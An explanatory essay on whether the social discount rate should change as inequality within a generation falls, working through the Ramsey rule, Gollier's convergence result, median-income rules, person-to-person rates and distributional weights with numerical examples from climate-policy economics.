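# Equality within and between generations: should the discount rate change as inequality falls?

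## The planner, the discount rate and two kinds of equality

Many public projects, such as sea walls, railways, forests and cuts in carbon emissions, cost money now and bring benefits decades later. To compare the two, economists reduce a future benefit by a set percentage for every year of delay and check whether what remains exceeds the cost. That percentage is the discount rate, and small differences in it matter a great deal over the long periods that climate policy covers. The best-known dispute about discounting is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, who disagreed about how much action on climate change is worth its cost. *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate by Greaves, attributes their disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, which were 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $250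 today at 1.4% and about $7 at 5%.

Economists usually calculate the discount rate as if everyone alive in a given year consumed the same amount. The calculation therefore covers equality between people alive at different times (intergenerational equity) but not among people alive at the same time (intragenerational equity). A planner who intends to narrow the gap between rich and poor over the next fifty years has to decide whether the discount rate should change as it narrows.

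Different kinds of equality can conflict. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski 2025) gives the medical example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others, so that equal access to it produces unequal health. Long-run planning involves a similar difficulty, because the more a poor country consumes today, the less it can invest for its later citizens.

### The planner and the welfare function

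The social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses a path of consumption and investment for a whole society. "Consumption" here covers ordinary goods and services and also things without a market price, such as clean air, for which economists estimate one. The planner ranks paths with a welfare function, a rule for adding up the wellbeing of different people at different dates. No constitution supplies such a rule, and economists, as Manski notes, have had to conjecture it. Most work on discounting uses this one:

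W = sum over all dates t of e^(−δt) × N(t) × u(c(t))

N(t) is the number of people alive at date t, c(t) is their average consumption, and u converts consumption into wellbeing. The factor e^(−δt) reduces the weight on later wellbeing at the yearly rate δ, the rate of pure time preference. With δ = 0, a headache in 2080 matters as much as one now. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (2014) was written by thirteen economists, many of whom hold that any higher rate is indefensible, except as an allowance for the chance that future people will not exist. One objection is that δ = 0 can require the present generation to save an enormous amount.

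The usual choice for u is c^(1−η) / (1−η), or the logarithm of c when η = 1. An extra unit of consumption then adds c^(−η) to a person's wellbeing. The parameter η, called inequality aversion, determines how fast this gain shrinks as the person gets richer. If η = 1, an extra unit does a quarter as much good for someone who consumes 40 as for someone who consumes 10. If η = 2, it does a sixteenth as much.

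The welfare function leaves out inequality within a generation because c(t) is a single average for everyone alive. Greaves calls this simplification "by any standards far from innocuous".

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a project takes one small unit of consumption from the average person today and returns R units at date t. Write u′(c) for the wellbeing that one more unit adds at consumption level c. The project costs u′(c₀) in wellbeing today, and its benefit, as the planner values it today, is e^(−δt) × R × u′(cₜ). The planner is indifferent when the two are equal:

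R = e^(δt) × u′(c₀) / u′(cₜ) = e^(δt) × (cₜ / c₀)^η

If average consumption grows at a steady rate g, then cₜ / c₀ = e^(gt), and R comes to e^((δ + ηg)t). To be worth doing, the project must earn more than

r = δ + η × g

a year. This is the Ramsey rule, after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem in 1928. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, reach it from the other end, by solving for the sum today that is worth $1 at date t.

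δ and r are both discount rates and are easy to confuse. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, explains each as a rate that an investment's return must exceed. An investment that turned wellbeing now into wellbeing next year would have to return more than δ, while an investment of dollars has to return more than r. A planner with δ = 0, who counts all generations' wellbeing alike, still discounts consumption as long as it is growing, because later dollars go to richer people. Arrow and colleagues give the example of 1.3% annual growth, which makes people more than thirteen times as rich over two centuries. If consumption were going to fall, the same planner would use a negative r.

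Kelleher uses "Ramsey rule" only for the narrower claim that the return on investment equals δ + ηg on the best available path. Real economies are probably not on that path, so the return on investment can differ from δ + ηg, and some economists prefer to base the discount rate on market returns. In 2003 the US Office of Management and Budget recommended using both 7%, based on the pre-tax return on private investment, and 3%, based on the yield on government bonds. Greaves separates two comparisons. A project that returns more than δ + ηg is better than consuming the money now, but whether it is better than another investment depends on what that investment would earn.

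The average discount rate from the present to a future date differs from the forward rate, which applies from one year to the next. Cropper and colleagues describe French guidance from 2005 that sets a forward rate of 4% for each of the first thirty years and 2% for each year after that. A benefit in year 60 is therefore discounted at 4% for thirty years and 2% for thirty, an average of 3%. For a benefit in year 300, the average is 2.2%. Changing the rate in year 30 means setting a new forward rate, and the average moves towards it only slowly as the date of the benefit gets later.

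### Where climate policy uses the rate

Climate economists do this arithmetic with integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy and the climate over a century or more. In these models, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming lowers later consumption. An economist can run the model once as it stands and once with an extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in a chosen year. The difference between the two consumption paths is the harm from that tonne. The present value of that harm is the social cost of carbon, which *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) treats as the measure of how strict climate policy should be.

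Because the harm lasts for centuries, the answer depends heavily on the discount rate. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2025) criticizes researchers for often presenting their choice of rate as a scientific result when it is an ethical one. It also criticizes the Trump administration for dismissing estimates of the social cost of carbon altogether.

### Measuring inequality at one date

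To bring inequality back in, a planner needs a measure of how much it costs. The British economist Anthony Atkinson supplied one in 1970. His equally distributed equivalent is the consumption level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. The Atkinson index, I, is the fraction by which that level falls short of the average, so that

equally distributed equivalent = average consumption × (1 − I)

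Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, one consuming 10 a head and the other 40, so that average consumption is 25. With η = 2, wellbeing is −1/c, which averages −(1/10 + 1/40)/2, or −1/16, across the groups. A society in which everyone consumed 16 would do equally well. The index is therefore 1 − 16/25 = 0.36, so the society could lose 36% of its consumption and be no worse off if it shared the rest equally. Van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2023), in *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty*, offer another interpretation, in which 16 is the sure amount a person would accept in place of a random draw from the two groups.

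The index depends on both the distribution and how much the planner dislikes inequality, which η measures. For the same two groups, the index falls to 0.20 if η = 1 and to zero if η = 0, when the planner cares only about the total.

### Two groups over fifty years

Suppose average consumption in the same society grows at 2% a year, compounded continuously, from 25 to 68 over fifty years. Population stays constant, δ = 0 and η = 2. The Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 0 + 2 × 2% = 4%. Because growth is steady, this is both the forward rate in every year and the average rate to year 50. A unit of consumption in year 50 is therefore worth 13.5% of a unit today.

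These values are realistic. Greaves lists the same three for the French guidance of 2005, though Cropper and colleagues read that guidance as closer to δ = 1% with slower, uncertain growth. The example assumes that growth is certain. Uncertainty would lower the rate a little. Arrow and colleagues put the reduction at about a quarter of a percentage point, using δ = 0, η = 2 and American data for 1889 to 1978.

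Average growth of 2% can leave the two groups in very different positions. They might keep their present shares, or converge completely, or the poor group might stay at 10 while all the growth goes to the rich.

| | Poor group | Rich group | Average | Atkinson index | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0.36 | 16 |
| Year 50, constant shares | 27.2 | 108.7 | 68 | 0.36 | 43.5 |
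| Year 50, full convergence | 68 | 68 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Year 50, poor group stuck at 10 | 10 | 125.9 | 68 | 0.73 | 18.5 |

The Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4% on all three paths because only average growth enters the formula. But the equally distributed equivalent more than quadruples with full convergence, while it hardly rises in half a century if the poor group stays at 10.

### What "changing the discount rate" can mean

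The phrase can refer to several different acts, and much of the disagreement about equality and discounting depends on which one a writer means.

The discount rate can change because consumption growth changes, even if the planner's values stay the same. If growth in the example slowed to 1%, the rate would drop from 4% to 2%. Inequality-adjusted rates work similarly, but they use growth in the equally distributed equivalent instead of growth in average consumption.

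If the planner instead raises δ from 0 to 1%, the discount rate rises to 5% and the present value of a unit in year 50 falls from 13.5% to 8.2%. The fall is the same whether the unit goes to the poor group or the rich one, so δ is poorly suited to addressing the gap between them. A planned change in δ may also make the plan time-inconsistent, meaning that steps that look best today may no longer look best when they fall due. Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi (2023), in *Discounting under inequality and lobbyists disagreement*, use a rate of this kind. They average the time preferences of different groups, giving more weight to groups that consume more, so the result changes when consumption shifts between groups.

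η affects both the discount rate and the weight given to the poor today. If the planner lowers it from 2 to 1, the discount rate halves to 2%, and the value of an extra unit for the poor group today falls from sixteen times to four times that of a unit for the rich group. While average consumption grows, a planner who is more averse to inequality discounts the future more heavily, because people in the future will be richer. Cropper and colleagues point out that η also measures aversion to risk, which is one reason economists disagree about its value. η can at least be kept separate from δ. In *Intergenerational Discounting and Inequality*, Nesje and Piacquadio characterise the welfare functions in which attitudes to time and attitudes to inequality are separate components.

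Finally, the planner can leave δ and η alone and multiply each gain or loss by a distributional weight that is larger for poorer people. The Ramsey rate stays at 4%, but the ranking of projects changes. Some economists would instead express the same concern through the rate itself. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) reject using one rate for all public investments and let it vary with, among other things, who gains and who loses. On the path where the poor group never gets past 10, a project that takes a unit from that group now and pays the same group in year 50 needs no return to break even, because its members will be as poor then as they are today.

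Weights and discount rates are partly linked because generations overlap. Eden (2021), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, breaks a transfer between distant generations into a series of smaller ones. Some move consumption between years of one person's life, and the others move it between an older and a younger person alive in the same year. If the market interest rate is 6%, a social discount rate of 1.5% then implies that it is worth taking $1 from a 70-year-old to give 10 cents to a 20-year-old. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) limits this inference, because in an economy where people differ in their circumstances and in the constraints they face, one cannot infer how a planner ranks the young against the old from a schedule of discount rates alone.

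Economists have given broadly four answers to how a planner who wants more equality should treat the discount rate. Gollier (2010), in *Discounting, Inequalities and Economic Convergence*, and van der Ploeg and colleagues let the rate vary with inequality, so that it rises when poorer people are catching up. Others would keep equality out of the rate and pursue it through distributional weights or transfers, because gainers and losers differ from project to project. A planner can also make equality the goal of the plan itself, as *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity* (2021) does for two countries that each produce and consume from their own capital. Mousavi and Kohan Sefidi would set a low rate while inequality is high and reset it once the groups are in balance.

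## The case for a discount rate that follows inequality

Gollier and two economists who have built on his work, Johannes Emmerling and Ben Groom, would keep the planner's values, δ and η, fixed and let the discount rate change as the distribution of consumption changes. They object to the Ramsey rule's use of average consumption, because changes in the average can be a poor guide to changes in individual people's consumption.

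Gollier accepts that an average person can represent an unequal society if everyone can borrow, lend and insure freely. In the two-group example, full convergence raises the poor group's consumption from 10 to 68 over fifty years and the rich group's from 40 to 68. With δ = 0 and η = 2, a member of the poor group would gain by borrowing at any rate below 7.7% a year, because their consumption will grow so much, and a member of the rich group would gain by lending at any rate above 2.1%. In a working credit market the two would trade until a single rate suited both, and it would no longer matter who paid for a small public project. Gollier argues that such a market is unrealistic over long periods because borrowers cannot bind themselves to repay. Even members of the European Union were reluctant to share one another's risks during the Greek debt crisis in 2010. Without such a market, the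 value of a project depends on who pays for it and who benefits, so the planner has to settle both before calculating a discount rate.

### Projects with equal shares

Gollier settles it in the simplest way. His project takes one small unit of consumption from every person today and returns R units to every person at date t. Write E[ ] for the average across everyone alive at a date. The break-even return follows by the same steps as in the Ramsey rule, with E[c^(−η)], the average value of an extra unit to actual people, in place of its value to an average person:

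R = e^(δt) × E[c₀^(−η)] / E[cₜ^(−η)]

Writing R as e^(rt) and taking logarithms gives the discount rate:

r = δ − (1/t) × ln( E[cₜ^(−η)] / E[c₀^(−η)] )

If everyone consumed the same amount at each date, this would be the Ramsey rule again.

The Atkinson index makes the difference easier to see, though the planner has to calculate it with an aversion of 1 + η instead of η. The reason is that the formula contains the value of an extra unit, c^(−η), and not wellbeing itself, and c^(−η) falls with consumption exactly as the wellbeing function of a planner with aversion 1 + η rises. Let I be the index at that higher aversion and c̄ average consumption. Then E[c^(−η)] equals [c̄ × (1 − I)]^(−η), and substituting this at both dates gives

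r = δ + ηg + (η/t) × ln[ (1 − Iₜ) / (1 − I₀) ]

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule. The third is positive if inequality falls between today and date t, negative if it rises and zero if it stays the same.

In the two-group society, the index at aversion 3 is 0.45 today. Full convergence brings it to zero by year 50, so the third term is (2/50) × ln(1/0.55), or 2.4%. The discount rate is then 6.4% instead of 4%. If the two groups keep their shares, the rate stays at 4%. If the poor group never rises above 10, the index rises to 0.79 and the rate is 0.1%.

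That last figure follows from how people's growth rates are weighted, though it looks extreme for an economy that grows at 2% a year. At any moment, the equal-shares rate is δ plus η times a weighted average of people's growth rates, where each person's weight is proportional to c^(−η). At the start of the example, the poor group's growth counts sixteen times as much as the rich group's. When the poor group's growth is zero, the weighted average is therefore close to zero, and the planner has little reason to discount.

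### Projects that follow consumption

Few governments raise money by charging everyone the same sum. Gollier names costs and benefits in proportion to income as a case for later work, and the same steps cover it. Suppose each person pays and receives in proportion to what he or she consumes at the time. A total of one unit per head is then worth E[c^(1−η)] / c̄, which equals c̄^(−η) × (1 − I)^(1−η), with the index now at the ordinary aversion η. The discount rate becomes

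r = δ + ηg + ((η − 1)/t) × ln[ (1 − Iₜ) / (1 − I₀) ]

In the example, full convergence lowers the index at aversion 2 from 0.36 to zero. This adds (1/50) × ln(1/0.64), or 0.9 percentage points, to the discount rate, bringing it to 4.9%. If the poor group stays at 10, the rate is 2.3%. The rich now pay most of the cost and collect most of the benefit, so the condition of the poor affects the result much less.

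The adjustment disappears when η = 1. With logarithmic wellbeing, 1% of consumption is worth the same to everyone, so a project that costs everybody 1% and later pays everybody 1% has the same value however unequal the society is. This seriously limits the argument, because η = 1 is a common choice, used by both Stern and the UK Treasury. A planner who uses that value can apply the plain Ramsey rule to projects whose costs and benefits are proportional to consumption. Below η = 1 the sign reverses, and convergence lowers the rate. How far inequality should move the discount rate therefore depends almost as much on how the project's costs and benefits are distributed as on inequality itself.

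### Before and after an equality target

Suppose the planner in the example intends to reach equality by year 20, with average consumption still growing at 2%. Everyone will consume 37.3 in that year. For a project with equal shares, the average discount rate from today to year 20 is 10%. From year 20 onwards, no inequality remains, so the forward rate is the plain Ramsey rate of 4%.

The rate drops from 10% to 4% without any change in δ or η, and today's plan already includes the lower rate for the years after the target. A planner who recalculates the rate in year 20 for the next thirty years will also get 4%, so the plan is time-consistent. If the poor group later fell behind again, the forward rate would go below 4%, again with δ and η unchanged.

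The average rate to year 50 is (20 × 10% + 30 × 4%)/50, or 6.4%, the same as when convergence takes the full fifty years. The average rate to any date depends only on the distribution today and the distribution at that date, so the speed of equalisation affects the value of benefits that arrive before equalisation is complete, but not the value of later ones.

Reaching equality therefore causes a one-time reduction in the value of future benefits. Once the target is met, a benefit with equal shares is worth 30% of what the Ramsey rule would give, whether it arrives in year 20, 50 or 200. This reduction adds 2.4 percentage points to the average discount rate over fifty years, but only 0.6 over two hundred. A planner who applied 6.4% to every future year would count the reduction repeatedly and badly undervalue the distant benefits that matter most in climate policy.

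### Permanent inequality and prudence

Gollier asked under what general conditions inequality changes the discount rate, starting with the case where inequality stays constant. If everyone's consumption grows by the same factor k, then E[cₜ^(−η)] is k^(−η) times E[c₀^(−η)], the starting distribution cancels, and the rate is the same as in an equal society. This holds however unequal the society is, and also when growth is uncertain, as long as the uncertainty is the same for everyone.

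The cancellation depends on η being the same at every level of consumption, so it fails if people need some minimum to live on. In Gollier's example, an extra unit of consumption is worth (c − 1)^(−2) to someone consuming c, which makes 1 the subsistence level. Half the population consumes 2 and half consumes 10, δ is 2%, and over one year everyone's consumption either falls by 2% or rises by 6%, with equal chances. The discount rate for that year is 8.0%, compared with 6.1% if everyone consumed 6. People close to subsistence gain a great deal from a little growth, so the planner expects their need for extra consumption to ease quickly and discounts more. But a small loss also hurts them a great deal. If expected growth were zero, with consumption equally likely to rise or fall by 4%, inequality would lower the rate from 1.3% to 0.1%.

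So permanent inequality can either raise or lower the discount rate once a subsistence level is included. Gollier's general conditions involve the fourth and fifth derivatives of the wellbeing function, and he calls these results "essentially negative".

Gollier gets a clearer answer for convergence. He defines more convergence as high growth rates going more often to people who start poor, while the starting levels and the set of growth rates stay the same. Suppose two people start with consumption of 10 and 40, and one will double their consumption while the other will quadruple it. If the rich person gets the faster growth, they end at 20 and 160. If the poor person gets it, they end at 40 and 80.

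This swap narrows the gap, which makes an extra unit for each of them less valuable later and so raises the discount rate. It also lowers the discount rate by reducing average consumption from 90 to 60, because a high growth rate adds less when it applies to a small base. Gollier proves that the effect of the narrower gap always outweighs the effect of lower average consumption if, and only if, relative prudence is greater than one at every level of consumption. Economists use relative prudence, −c × u‴(c) / u″(c), to measure how much people save as a precaution against risk. The condition comes from the cross-derivative of the value of an extra unit, u′(zy), with respect to the starting level z and the growth factor y. This cross-derivative is u″ + zy × u‴, which is positive exactly when relative prudence exceeds one.

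The usual wellbeing function has relative prudence of 1 + η, so it passes the test for any planner who minds inequality at all. The test is easier to pass in the two-group example, where any positive prudence is enough. This is because average growth is 2% on every path, so convergence does not reduce average consumption.

Prudence matters here because Gollier treats inequality as a form of risk. Behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows whose life they will lead, an unequal society is a risky one. Convergence makes the future less risky than the present, so prudent people have less reason to save for it.

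### How large the effect is for the world

To estimate the size of the effect, Gollier divided the world into 13 regions, compared their GDP per head in 1969 and 2009, and assumed δ = 0 and η = 2. Poorer regions grew faster. An income 1% lower in 1969 was associated with about 0.26% more growth over the forty years. Including this relationship in the formula gives a discount rate of 4.06%, compared with 1.96% if growth had been unrelated to initial income.

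In the abstract of the same working paper, Gollier instead writes that convergence triples the rate, to "more than 6%", and a footnote puts it at 6.45%. The figures differ because, with the regional incomes in his table, the formula gives 4.06% if the forty years start from the incomes of 2009 and about 6.4% if they start from those of 1969. The 1.96% comes from growth between 1969 and 2009, so it should be compared with the higher figure, and 4.06% is better read as a projection for the forty years after 2009. The abstract of the journal version, *Discounting, inequality and economic convergence* (Gollier, 2015), keeps the theoretical results but drops the number.

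The 1.96% is also a less neutral baseline than it seems. When growth is unrelated to starting income, some poor regions fall further behind and some rich ones pull further ahead. If all 13 regions had grown at the same average pace, the rate would have been 4.52%. Compared with that rate, convergence added about two percentage points between 1969 and 2009. The rest of the apparent tripling came from using a baseline in which inequality grows.

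Much of it was also due to China. When China is excluded, Gollier gets 2.97% and 3.58%, and the link between low income and fast growth is no longer statistically significant. In his data, China had an income of $128 a head in 1969, and at η = 2 it accounts for almost three-quarters of the world's total of c^(−η) in that year. A rule that gives the poorest people nearly all the weight will always be sensitive to what happens to them. It is just as sensitive to what the data leave out, and Gollier's data leave out income differences within each region.

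Emmerling (2017), in *Discounting and intragenerational equity*, uses projections of future inequality instead. With projected convergence between countries, he estimates a global discount rate about twice the Ramsey rate. For the United States, where he expects inequality to keep growing, his estimate is 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the Ramsey rate. One sentence of his abstract has the direction backwards, with falling inequality lowering the rate. That cannot be right, because it contradicts both estimates, and in his formula as van der Ploeg and colleagues reproduce it, a fall in inequality raises the rate.

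Together, the two estimates could require a government to use different discount rates even for projects that pay off over the same decades. American spending on a nuclear power station mainly affects Americans, so the relevant inequality is that among Americans. American spending on emission cuts affects the whole world, where inequality may be moving in the opposite direction. If so, the theory implies a rate below the Ramsey rate for the power station and one well above it for emission cuts.

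People also enjoy the environment unequally. *Intergenerational Discounting with Intragenerational Inequality in Consumption and the Environment* (Yamaguchi, 2018) splits the discount rate into an effect of growth and an effect of distribution, then adds population change and unequal enjoyment of the environment. In its numerical examples, the distribution effect is negative and can lower the rate by 1 to 3 percentage points. A planner who looked only at incomes could therefore conclude that inequality was falling and raise the rate when a wider measure would justify lowering it.

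### The median-income version

This is hard to put into a government manual because it requires a forecast of the whole distribution of consumption. In *Discounting and the Representative Median Agent*, Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfeld (2017) reduce the forecast to two familiar statistics, the growth rates of mean and median income.

They assume that consumption is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Median consumption is then e^μ, and average consumption is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is higher because a few large incomes pull it up. The equally distributed equivalent is e^(μ + (1 − η)σ²/2). If inequality grows, σ² rises and the mean grows faster than the median. The difference between the two growth rates is all that the planner needs to know about the change in inequality, and the growth of the equally distributed equivalent is

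mean growth + η × (median growth − mean growth)

Emmerling and colleagues put this into the Ramsey rule in place of average growth:

r = δ + η × mean growth + η² × (median growth − mean growth)

η appears squared because it does two jobs. It determines how much a change in inequality matters at one date, and then how much the resulting growth matters between dates. An economist can also give the two jobs to separate parameters, as van der Ploeg and colleagues do.

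At η = 1 the formula becomes δ plus median growth, so the median person replaces the average person. This gives some theoretical support to a practice that official bodies had already recommended on practical grounds.

Emmerling and colleagues assume that everyone shares the project's costs and benefits equally, but equal shares would produce a different formula from theirs. Van der Ploeg and colleagues, who include Emmerling and Groom, draw the distinction six years later. The median rule gives the value of a small change in the equally distributed equivalent without specifying whose consumption changes. If everyone receives the same amount, the multiplier on the gap between median and mean growth is η(η + 1) instead of η². If the amounts are proportional to consumption, it is η(η − 1), so the median rule lies halfway between the two.

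The table compares the three for the two-group example and for American incomes from 1979 to 2013, when the mean grew by 0.77% a year and the median by 0.49%. All the rates use δ = 0 and η = 2.

| | Ramsey rule | Equal shares | Equally distributed equivalent (median rule) | Shares that follow consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, full convergence | 4% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Two groups, poor stuck at 10 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
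| United States, 1979–2013 | 1.5% | −0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

All three rules lower the American rate, by amounts ranging from half a percentage point to more than one and a half. Van der Ploeg and colleagues prefer the equally distributed equivalent, partly because it is simpler and partly because they think policymakers assess inequality in much the same way, by first judging how unequal a society is and then comparing dates. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the resulting rate does not correspond to any particular way of paying for a project.

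Emmerling and colleagues apply the rule to 25 countries. Median income grew more slowly than mean income in fifteen and faster in ten, including France, Spain, the Netherlands and Norway. At η = 2, the adjustment is −0.9 percentage points for the United Kingdom and +0.6 for Spain. The extremes are −3.1 for Belgium and +2.8 for Estonia, each measured over fifteen years or less. At η = 1, most adjustments are much smaller, and only those for Belgium and Estonia exceed 0.3 points in either direction. Published estimates of η range from 0.4 to 4, and because the rule squares η, a planner's choice within that range can matter more than the income data.

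In a longer version of the paper, Emmerling and colleagues answer a political objection. A government that adopted the rule would have to publish a forecast of inequality and build it into every appraisal. A left-wing government that assumed rising inequality would be forecasting its own failure, and one that assumed falling inequality could be accused of wishful thinking. They reply that the British discount rate already assumes 2% growth, although growth is one of the main issues on which parties compete. Officials base that figure on past data and could do the same for median growth. As a compromise, Emmerling and colleagues suggest using the adjusted rate only as a check on the standard one.

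The comparison with growth works for a government that takes the distribution as given, but less well for a planner who means to change it, because past data are a poor guide to a policy that has not begun. Such a planner has to base the rate on the plan, and if the equalisation fails, the rate will have been too high for every project assessed in the meantime. In the example, a planner who counted on full convergence would have rejected any equal-shares project that returned less than 6.4%. If the poor group had stayed at 10, any such project returning more than 0.1% would have been worth doing.

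### Does a higher rate punish equalisation?

An egalitarian may find this approach perverse because it appears to justify doing less for future generations when a planner reduces inequality than when the planner neglects it. If the planner in the example commits to closing the gap, the discount rate for equal-shares projects rises from 4% to 6.4%, and the present value of a unit in year 50 falls from 13.5% to 4.1%. Sea walls and emission cuts that would have passed at the lower rate now fail. A planner who leaves the poor group at 10 for half a century uses a rate close to zero and approves nearly all of them.

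Gollier argues that large inequality today, compared with the future, makes investment more painful now. When a project takes a unit from everyone, the poor group in the example bears 94% of the loss in wellbeing, because its members consume only 10 while the rich consume 40. Fifty years later, on the path of full convergence, the benefit goes to people who all consume 68. The high rate protects today's poor from giving up consumption for a generation in which nobody is poor. On the other path, the rate is near zero, not as a reward for neglect, but because half the people in year 50 will need the extra unit as badly as the poor do today.

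The objection also rests on a misunderstanding of the discount rate, which values small additions to a consumption path the planner has already chosen and does not show whether that path was a good choice. To decide whether to equalise, the planner uses the welfare function, under which moving a small unit from the rich group to the poor group today does sixteen times as much good as harm. The high early rate is also a reason to spend on people who are poor today, because with equality due in year 20, a unit for everyone now is worth more than seven times as much as a unit for everyone then.

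Gollier's answer depends on the poor paying their share. If the rich group alone paid for a project whose benefits everyone shared in year 50, the required return would be 2.1%, which is lower than the Ramsey rate. On the same path, the equal-shares rule requires 6.4%.

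## The case for keeping equality out of the discount rate

Because the required return depends so much on who pays, two groups of economists conclude that a single discount rate for a whole society should not be used to address equality. One group would instead weight each gain and loss by the circumstances of the person it falls on. The other would discount at the return on capital, regardless of who pays or gains, and leave equality to taxes and transfers.

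### Rates between particular people

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, begin with the smallest possible investment, in which one person gives up a little consumption today so that another can have more at date t. The return at which the planner is indifferent is the person-to-person discount rate for that pair. With the usual wellbeing function it is

rate = δ + (η/t) × ln(beneficiary's consumption at date t / payer's consumption today)

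If both people consume the average, this is the Ramsey rule. The table applies it, with δ = 0 and η = 2, to the path where the poor group's consumption stays at 10 for fifty years while the rich group's rises from 40 to 125.9.

| Who pays today | Who benefits in year 50 | Discount rate | Units the project must return for each unit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Poor | −5.5% | 0.06 |
| Poor | Poor | 0% | 1 |
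| Rich | Rich | 4.6% | 9.9 |
| Poor | Rich | 10.1% | 159 |

The Ramsey rate of 4% is wrong for all four pairs.

Most projects have many payers and many beneficiaries. To get a rate for the whole project, the planner works out the return each payer would require, given the mix of beneficiaries, and averages these returns, weighted by each payer's contribution. With equal shares, a rich payer requires 0.12 units and a poor payer 1.99. The average is 1.06, or 0.1% a year, which is the inequality-adjusted rate for this path.

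Fleurbaey and Zuber split the project's discount rate into three parts: the growth of average consumption, the change in equality within generations, and a term for how far the costs and benefits fall on the poor. The inequality-adjusted rule covers the first two, and in the example these two lower the rate from 4% to 0.1%. The third can lower it by another 5.7 percentage points or raise it by 10. Anyone who publishes a single rate for society is therefore assuming something about who pays and who gains.

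Fleurbaey and Zuber still express all this as a discount rate, which changes with the date of the benefit even when neither person's consumption does. If the beneficiary in the table's top row still consumes 10 but receives the money in year 100 instead of year 50, the rate changes from −5.5% to −2.8%. A unit is worth sixteen times as much to the beneficiary as to the payer in both cases, but the formula spreads that factor over more years in the second. Stating the factor itself would be clearer. Fleurbaey and Zuber come close to this conclusion when they warn that comparing a climate policy's total return with one benchmark rate may be "at best quite roundabout and at worst very misleading".

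### When the long-run rate is negative

Over several centuries, the exact shares matter less and less. A unit of consumption loses value every year if it goes to someone whose consumption keeps growing, but not if it goes to someone who stays poor. Eventually almost all the value of a widely shared benefit comes from its poorest recipients, however small their share. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, without risk, the discount rate approaches the rate between the worst-off people today and the worst-off at the later date. In *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (2012), they illustrate the result with RICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model with twelve world regions.

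Risk makes the worst scenarios count for more. If a project does the most good in scenarios where the future poor are poorest, the planner should discount it at the rate for those scenarios. That rate is negative if the worst-off people then will be poorer than the worst-off people today. Suppose warming pushes the poor group from 10 down to 8 by year 50. The rate is then −0.9% if today's poor pay to help the future poor, and −6.4% if today's rich pay. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, argue that emissions cuts are this kind of project because future growth is uncertain, the cuts are worth most if the climate turns out badly, and the poorest populations may be the most vulnerable.

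The argument depends on those scenarios more than on any egalitarian principle, as a numerical example in *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* illustrates. The rich start with five times the consumption of the poor, and η is 2. There is a 90% chance that consumption grows by 1.5% a year for the rich and 1.3% for the poor, and a 10% chance that nobody's consumption changes. A project that pays only if growth fails has a discount rate of zero at every horizon. One that pays the same in either case has a rate of 2.1% over 50 years, 1.8% over 100 and still about 0.5% over 500. For a project whose return is one percentage point higher if growth fails, the paper gives rates of −1.9% over 50 years and −1.2% over 100. The minus signs must be mistakes, because nobody in the example becomes poorer than today and the formula gives the same figures with a plus. So even a 10% chance of permanent stagnation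 does not make the rate negative unless some people end up worse off than the poor are now.

Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate that their long-run approximation might take more than 3,000 years to come within a percentage point of the true rate when a project's benefits are spread over billions of people.

### Distributional weights

A distributional weight states the factor directly. If the planner measures everything in units of the average person's consumption, the weight on a person's gain or loss is

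weight = (average consumption / the person's consumption)^η

Today the average is 25, so with η = 2 the weight is 6.25 for the poor group and 0.39 for the rich group. In year 50, if the poor group is still at 10, the average is 68 and the weights are 46.2 and 0.29. The planner discounts at the ordinary Ramsey rate of 4%, which multiplies everything in year 50 by 0.135. A unit for the poor group then has a discounted weight of 6.25, the same as today, and a unit for the rich group has 0.04.

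Suppose a sea wall would cost the rich group 100 today and save the poor group 60 in year 50, and both sums are small for each person. Without distributional weights, the benefit is worth 8 today, so the wall fails the cost-benefit test. With the weights, the cost is 39 and the benefit is 375, so it passes. The discount rate is 4% in both calculations, so anyone who disagrees with the second result can see that the difference comes from the weights.

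Azar and Sterner applied this approach to climate damage in *Discounting and distributional considerations in the context of global warming* (1996, reprinted 2017). They assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide costs rich and poor countries alike 1.5% of their income, and they set δ at zero and η at 1. They estimated the harm from one more ton of carbon at $260 to $590, depending on whether they counted 300 or 1,000 years of damage. That was 50 to 100 times the estimate from Nordhaus's DICE model. They attribute the difference almost entirely to the discount rate, the weight on losses in poor countries, and a more accurate model of the carbon cycle.

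Weighted estimates like these depend on whose money serves as the unit. In the two-group society, a loss of 1 for a poor person is worth 1 in that person's own money, 6.25 in the average person's and 16 in a rich person's, because a rich person has to give up sixteen units to suffer as much. Tol (2013), in *Modified Ramsey Discounting for Climate Change*, calculates the effect using FUND, a model with sixteen regions. With δ at 1% and η at 1, the social cost of carbon is $7 per tonne of carbon without weights and $24 in the money of a person with the world's average income. The same harm ranges from $77 in Australia and New Zealand to $176 in Japan and South Korea when measured in the money of the rich regions that would pay for the emission cuts. These higher figures are the right ones to compare with what those regions would spend. The $24 figure should be compared only with costs that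 are also weighted.

Tol also proves that a payer who uses a separate discount rate for each victim gets the same answer as one who uses these regional weights, so person-to-person rates and distributional weights express the same judgement.

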